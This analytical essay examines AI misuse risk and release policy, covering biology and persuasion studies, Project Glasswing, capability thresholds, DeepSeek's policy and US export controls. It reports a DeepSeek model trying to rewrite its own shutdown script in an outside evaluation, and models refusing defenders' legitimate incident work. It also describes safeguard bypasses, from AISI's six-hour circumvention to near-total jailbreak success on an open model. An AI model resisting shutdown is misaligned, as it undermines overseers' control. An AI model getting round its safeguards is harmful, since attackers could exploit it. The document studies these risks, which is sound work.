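The best evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much AI models helped people with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

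Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual success rates, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. The main result is therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence that AI does not help.

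Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the other tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. However, they chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate's uncertainty range included no benefit.

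The participants' difficulties help explain why. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners did not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show someone how to handle cells.

The trial may understate the current danger because participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. But the trial may also overstate the danger, since the companies had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests, and an ordinary customer might have got less help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

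### Why a result for beginners does not settle the matter

A beginner who tries to make a virus will probably fail at the practical work, where written advice is of limited use. A trained team can already grow cells, but may be stuck on one design question or one experiment that keeps failing. A model that can solve that problem could enable the team to succeed while barely helping the beginner.

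Experts can also make better use of an unreliable model. Suppose a model gives five possible explanations for a failed experiment and only one is right. An experienced biologist might dismiss three immediately and test the other two within a week, while a beginner might spend months on the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies.

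The argument has a limit when applied to skilled groups. They can do more without AI, so their *p*₀ is higher than a beginner's and the model may have less to add. But a skilled group could cause much more damage if it succeeded, so a small increase in its chances might matter more than a large increase in a beginner's. Measuring that increase would require a separate study with trained participants, and some of the results might be too dangerous to publish.

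Developers' judgements of their own models have become less reassuring. Zhang reports that before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model. Other open models did about as well, so by that measure the release added little risk. However, Zhang says OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

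In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It released the model and warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next level of danger with its current methods. Nine months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in biology.

These are judgements about ability, based mainly on tests, and a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. But better testing may not resolve the doubt. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

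### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

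AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

In the last study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. The experiments therefore measured real changes in opinion and behaviour, but not harm, because the cause was a good one. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter can ignore a political message. And a change of opinion recorded straight after a 14-minute chat may not last until an election.

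It is not clear that the newest models add much here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that the number of facts in an AI's replies mattered more than the size of the model. One study reported a significant benefit from tailoring messages to the individual, while another reported only a small one. If an older model can supply enough relevant facts, a campaign or a fraudster could get most of the benefit without the latest release.

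Restricting access could also make some of the harm worse. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that elections, lobbying and fundraising might come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. If only one party in an election has it, the other lacks a tool that broad access would have given both. Broad access does not help much against fraud, because the victim of a scam is not competing with the scammer and may not know they are being targeted.

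### How much do safeguards stop?

A developer that hosts a model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. An attacker has to get past all of these safeguards, and the developer can repair any that fail.

AISI's expert testers still found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. This result is from one model and may not hold for its successors. It suggests that in spring 2026 these safeguards could stop casual misuse but would have delayed a skilled and determined group by less than a day.

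Monitoring gives the developer another chance to stop misuse when safeguards fail. The group that Anthropic described in 2025 got past Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. By then the group had broken into some of its targets. Such a delay may be acceptable when victims can recover, but not when a user has already learned how to make a weapon.

Stricter safeguards also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team asked leading models to help reconstruct the attack. According to course material from SANS, a security training organisation, the models refused because their guardrails could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. Vetting users can reduce this problem, but a small organisation might not have applied for approval before it needs help.

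Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses every layer of protection except the model's own training. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the safeguards built into the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests involving weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attempts to bypass them that required little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested. Better safety training would not have solved the problem, since users can remove it from an open model.

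A sensible estimate of the marginal risk of an open release would therefore assume that attackers face no safeguards. AISI's tests with safeguards off come close to that situation, so they are a better guide to the risk of publishing a model's weights than to the risk of selling access to it.

### Does the modest damage so far settle it?

Sceptics can point out that several years of broad access have done less damage than many people feared. The Canadian permit system was offline for three days. The attacks on the European Commission and the British pensions department caused disruption, but neither government reported lasting damage. ARTEX relies on familiar techniques and doesn't conceal its activity by default. The NCSC thinks tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect. In biology, the largest experiment found no significant effect on whether beginners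 could complete the work. On this view, it is sensible to repair known weaknesses faster, since attackers will have other tools whatever one company decides.

This argument is strong for harms that happen often, because companies and governments deal with enough frauds and break-ins to notice if they become more common or more costly. They can then adjust access or defences as they learn. But the most recent evidence on cyberattacks is less reassuring. Haigh now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, which many will find difficult, especially if they depend on old systems that are hard to update.

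The record is much less informative about rare and severe harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% a year, and broad access to a new model doubles it to 2%. Four years without an attack would be 96% likely at the lower risk and 92% likely at the higher one, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that access had not raised the risk. If such an attack would kill a million people, the extra risk would amount to an average of 10,000 deaths a year. These figures are invented, but they show that broad access can add a large expected harm for years before any attack occurs.

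The record also comes mostly from weaker models, so it is a poor guide to the harm from a model that can break into a simulated company network on every attempt.

Sceptics can fairly reply that no period without severe harm, however long, could disprove a sufficiently rare risk, so the argument could justify restricting almost anything. People who want restrictions should therefore have to describe a specific route to severe harm and show that the model removes an obstacle on it. For cyberattacks, they can now point to tests and real incidents, but not yet to a measurement of how much the newest models add. For biology, the most useful missing evidence is a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, with current models and participants who already have laboratory experience.

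## Does giving a model to vetted users first buy useful time?

An attacker can use a flaw in a program only until someone repairs it. If a new model can find flaws that people have missed for years, its developer can let the people who maintain important software use it first, and sell it more widely after they have made repairs. Attackers then have fewer flaws to use when they get the model. The delay helps only if defenders use it to make repairs and attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere in the meantime.

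### Why a restriction cannot last

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner called the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". It is also known as an adaptation window. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

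She objected that such controls would have to become harsher every year. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once one company reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until the traces in the soil put anyone with a large enough plot of land under suspicion. In her view, a restriction can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it, so people should use the delay to prepare.

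Toner saw two ways to lengthen the window. Developers can keep new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Much of the preparation, such as training the staff of power companies or planning how to recover from a large attack, needs no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made the related argument that adaptation is a necessary complement to limits on what models can do.

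### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

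The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It later released the model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity work, the dangerous use, still blocked. By October security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

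OpenAI had started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Individuals could join by passing an automated identity check, and companies could apply for their teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI then added more access levels and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work, for the highest level. Customers who do not want OpenAI to keep records of their requests may face limits on these models, because OpenAI could not see how they were using them.

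According to Neowin, Anthropic gave access to a small number of companies, while OpenAI opened its security model to thousands of developers. OpenAI was more selective with the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it first offered to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI similarly split its September release of GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary customers got the general model, and OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted users.

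Google's restricted phase was much shorter. On 30 September, it showed Gemini 4 Argon to the public but gave access only to a small group of testers working on cyber defence (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Sada El-Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا.. المميزات والأسعار وطريقة الاستخدام* calls the programme Fairwind. On 13 October, Google declared the model available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), though in the Gemini app only people on its Pro and Ultra plans had access, according to Oberoi (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*).

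Thirteen days is too short for most organisations to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes. Google said it opened the model after safety testing with government and cybersecurity teams (Okonji, 2026, *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App*), so the testers may have spent the time mainly checking Argon itself. Such testing is a good reason for a short delay, but it is different from giving defenders a head start, and a company that announces "trusted testers first" may mean either.

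### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing has the best public record of how defenders used early access. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

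Work on open-source software has gone much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and either an outside security firm has to check each possible flaw before Anthropic reports it or the maintainers have to check it afterwards. The May figures in the table come from the progress report and a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic tracks its findings (Anthropic, 2026).

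| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting a patch tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 a month over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

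The backlog looks somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers may repair a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are wrong or describe a bug that nobody could exploit. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those will never need a patch.

In May Anthropic said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had finished patching, so it leaves out the ones that had been waiting longest. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A patch protects only the people who install it, and installation can take much longer.

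Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is the most persistent critic of these results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports the lower figure.

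The ledger may be out of date. Between early September and November, its count of fixes rose by 15, while the dashboard's rose by 208. But outsiders can't tell which count is right, and both are small compared with the number of reports. Garrity's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is less fair, because nobody had yet checked most of those findings or told a maintainer about them.

Garrity's evidence on quality is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

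Anthropic's outside reviewers, by contrast, judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be real. Both results can be true, because the reviewers count any genuine bug, including one that a maintainer has no reason to fix. The maintainers' judgement matters more for working out how much safer people are.

One comparison from May favours broader access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that ran on its public model Opus 4.7, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to fix their own code immediately, while volunteers have to deal with reports from strangers. The flaws that customers patched may also have been easier ones. Even so, giving a good model to many people who can fix their own software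 may prevent more attacks than using an excellent model to find flaws that then wait to be patched.

### How long the window lasts

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If so, defenders would have 8 to 14 months from the April launch.

By May, GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The institute's testers had also got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards within hours. Vetted users may therefore have had a head start of only weeks on this kind of attack over a skilled group willing to bypass those safeguards. But this was a single test, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did better on it. GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale five months after the launch of Glasswing,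 was clearly stronger.

Attackers who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards have to wait for someone to publish the weights of a similar model. On the institute's test, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was less than seven months behind Claude Opus 4.5. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could download an equally capable model by about November 2026. Open models were further behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, so the lag may be longer. It could also shrink suddenly if, as Toner warned, someone discovers a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

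Unauthorized people can also gain access to a restricted model. Members of a private Discord channel began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They had the login details of a member who worked for Anthropic as a contractor, and information from a data breach at the start-up Mercor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They reportedly built simple websites and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside vendor's systems, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*.

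The episode did little damage because these users wanted to play with the model and Anthropic, which still ran it, could shut them out. A thief who had copied the weights would have kept the model for good. Adding organisations to a vetted programme protects more software, but it also makes a leak more likely because there are more logins to steal.

### An illustration

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. The share left after *t* months is

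R(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/2)

After four months, 25% of the flaws remain, and after seven months about 9%. Three extra months would therefore remove nearly two-thirds of the flaws left at four months.

These numbers are invented, and the open-source record is very different. If the backlog in the table grew steadily, it averaged about 3,000 flaws, and maintainers patched about 100 a month, or roughly 3% of it. At that rate, fixing half would take about 21 months. About 88% would remain after four months and 79% after seven, so the same three extra months would achieve little. Money for maintainers might then do more good than a longer restriction. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for this kind of work, though the credits pay for the use of Claude, not for volunteers' time.

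The share of flaws fixed can also overstate how safe an organisation is, because an attacker may need only one. If a network has 20 exploitable flaws, each with the same independent chance of repair, and 25% of flaws remain overall, the chance that it has none left is about 0.3%. If 9% remain, the chance is about 16%. Defenders can reduce the risk by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, and by watching the network so that an attacker who gets in can't go far.

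Defenders also face a new set of flaws each time a stronger model appears. Some months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, all of high severity. Some may have been in new code, but others had probably been there all along and were too subtle for the earlier model to find. There is therefore still a case for giving defenders a head start with each new model, even if they had one with the last.

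### Whose software gets protected

Anthropic chose mostly large American technology companies as the first Glasswing partners. There is a sensible reason for this, since billions of people use the products that these companies repair. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but after the June expansion it had admitted about 200. A small organisation that is left out still benefits from repairs to shared software, but those repairs don't cover programs written only for it. It could even become less safe, because criminals may turn to smaller companies if large ones become harder to break into.

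Developers have tried to reach such organisations without giving them the model. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and give them a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't give Mythos 5 other instructions, so it is much harder to misuse. OpenAI lets approved security firms use GPT-5.5 in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

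This is probably the best answer to the problem of small organisations, at least for those that can pay. The developer still has to decide what counts as defence. A list of flaws in a company's code is as useful to someone who has stolen the code as it is to the company, so the developer also has to trust that customers own the code they scan.

### Danger as advertising

When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, it also advertises how capable the model is. Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking this kind of publicity when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details.

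He is right that the publicity was valuable and that outsiders could check very little at first, but his claim about the model is harder to accept. Mozilla's results and the British tests showed a large improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, although GPT-5.5's performance suggests that the lead over rivals was small. A fair comparison would give several models the same code and budget, then count the flaws that maintainers confirm.

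Garrity adds that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The figure is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic was trying to get flaws fixed before anyone exploited them, and a successful programme would also produce a low number.

Anthropic has a partial answer to the complaint about trust. For each flaw in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that they haven't changed. This shows that Anthropic had recorded the flaw by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that another model would have missed it.

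The suspicion that the restriction was marketing is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show that the restriction was pointless. The harder question for Anthropic is whether the benefit justified making everyone else wait. Once it had released the general model with only the security work blocked, the public was giving up much less, so even modest repairs could justify the remaining restriction.

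### Why biology and persuasion are different

Giving vetted users early access suits software because the model that finds a flaw can often help repair it, and a developer can send one repair to millions of machines almost at once. An attacker who later gets the same model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair.

Biological defenses take longer to deploy than software patches. A model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous might also help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. That could take years, while a head start for vetted users in 2026 may last only months. The most useful preparations also take a long time to build. Toner's examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against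 many viruses.

Governments and companies can begin most of this work without access to the newest model. In 2025 Toner thought the window to prepare for models that help beginners make known pathogens was already open, and that people should start using it. Giving biologists early access can still speed up medical research, but it is a weak reason to expect that broad access will be safe a few months later. A developer may need to block dangerous biology requests for much longer than dangerous cyber requests.

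Giving vetted users a model first may not buy useful time against AI persuasion, since the newest models may add little to what older ones can already do. Nor can any group of defenders fix people's susceptibility to manipulation for them. Banks can add checks before large transfers and schools can teach children to recognise manipulation, but people still have to judge each message for themselves.

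Toner also excludes the danger that people lose control of the AI. Vetting keeps out users with bad intentions, but an honest hospital or software company could still lose control of a model that acts against its instructions.

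## Who decides what the public may use, and by what test?

A developer normally decides when the public may use its new model. But in June 2026 the US government intervened in two launches within two weeks, and since August the European Commission has had the legal power to take a model off the EU market. Companies and governments apply different tests, and a model that passes one can fail another.

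### Thresholds fixed in advance

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger protections or limits release. Zhang describes policies that use such thresholds as nested if-then commitments, in which a company must take a certain precaution if its model can do a certain dangerous thing, and a stricter one if the model can do something more dangerous. The idea dates from 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

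The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

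| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Sufficient safeguards before release |
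| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use known weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, and protection of the weights against theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help expert teams to make new weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes | Stronger protections, which Anthropic specifies in less detail |

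None of these thresholds automatically bars the public from a model. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, yet anyone can subscribe to it because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. The decision to release depends at least as much on safeguards as on ability, and the standard for "sufficient" safeguards is vaguer than the thresholds for ability. Safeguards can also fail quickly, as those on GPT-5.5 did in British tests.

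Measuring the ability is difficult too. The definitions use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be unable to show that a model was below its next threshold. A company can apply the stronger safeguards whenever it is unsure, as Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes done. But this is voluntary, and Zhang notes that nobody knows whether these commitments would hold under pressure.

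### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models are used worldwide, published a 12-page policy that sets out a different kind of test. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy.

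| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | The same approval, and a documented safety margin below the red line |

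A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so one that is mediocre overall could still be rated L3 for hacking.

DeepSeek also approves hosted access and open weights separately. Permission to offer a model through the website or API does not extend to publishing its weights, though DeepSeek has not closed any particular model (Exame, 2026). According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, every model considered for download must be tested without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

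ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on an outside evaluation, published in November by the safety organisation Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. A company that tested only its hosted service would have seriously underestimated how often the downloaded model does this.

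If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with weakened hacking skills, as Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports. Weakening a dangerous skill could preserve most of the benefit of open weights, but someone with enough data and computing power might restore it through further training.

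The policy is a large change on paper. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested its V3.2 model for safety before publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also gave DeepSeek a failing grade. DeepSeek was not unusual in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis analyzed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, according to Actualno.

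Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. DeepSeek must state in the model card, the document that accompanies each release, which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But the red lines have no numerical limits and rest mainly on expert judgement. DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin, so readers may learn that a margin exists but not how wide it is.

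### Should the bar move?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are mostly fixed, since they describe what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. DeepSeek's levels are relative to other models. A relative test tracks marginal risk, so a company doesn't have to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. It is also easier to run, because evaluators can give two models the same test and compare the results without knowing at what score the danger begins.

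The drawback is that the threshold rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of hacking, the best closed model scores 55, and the real danger starts at 60. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is rated L3. If a closed rival then launches a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L2. If another developer then publishes weights that score 70, it drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before.

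The red lines are supposed to prevent this, because they don't move with the competition. At L2 and L3, DeepSeek would have to notice that the model is past 60. But the published descriptions require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so an L1 model might not get the most important check. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which could expose a series of small increases. This would help only if DeepSeek also does it at L1 and is prepared to stop a release that looks harmless next to rival models.

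The comparison with closed models can also understate risk, because filters and monitoring keep attackers from freely using everything those models can do. An open model slightly behind the closed frontier could give attackers much more than they had, even though it is weaker than something already on sale. L2 is therefore not necessarily a small step up in risk. The comparison also depends on what rivals release. If they keep their best models in-house, DeepSeek will measure a lower closed frontier, and its own models will reach L3 sooner.

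Fixed tests go out of date. OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, which stops the baseline from rising as tools improve. But once many downloadable models can give that much help, blocking it in one more hosted model mostly hinders legitimate biologists. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms the risk has really changed, announces the adjustment and still protects its model better than the rival does.

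### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2. Because an attacker could retrain the models, OpenAI's researchers did so first, fine-tuning the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

The retrained model still did not reach High on the fixed test, and it trailed the closed model o3 on the relative test. The company concluded that it might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to publish. DeepSeek's current rules would probably have put gpt-oss at L2 in biology, because it roughly matched the best open models and fell just behind the best closed one.

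The case for publishing was reasonable, but gpt-oss coming just behind o3 on the practical biology test is little reassurance if the best models are all close to expert level. Zhang reports that the best open and closed models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert human performance on that test. These scores don't prove that the models are dangerous, since the test covered knowledge and not work with real materials.

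A company can combine the two approaches. It could use a relative test to avoid pointless restrictions where people can detect and repair the harm, as with most fraud. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, it would also need a fixed limit that does not loosen because of what rivals release.

### The US government's interventions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of cyber ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

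In the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often described them instead as a delay before public release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The models had been public for only days. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

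The letter warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown cites reports that a US company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities.

Anthropic complied but objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a frontier model if the government applied that standard to every company. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

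Anthropic was right that a single bypass is a poor test, since determined experts have also bypassed its competitors' safeguards. A better test would be based on what the bypass reveals, how many people could use it and how quickly the developer can close it. The government may have had classified evidence about what this bypass revealed. If Fable's hidden abilities went well beyond anything else on sale, a short suspension while Anthropic repaired the safeguard would have been defensible. Stamos's review suggests they did not, but he could not have seen everything the government saw.

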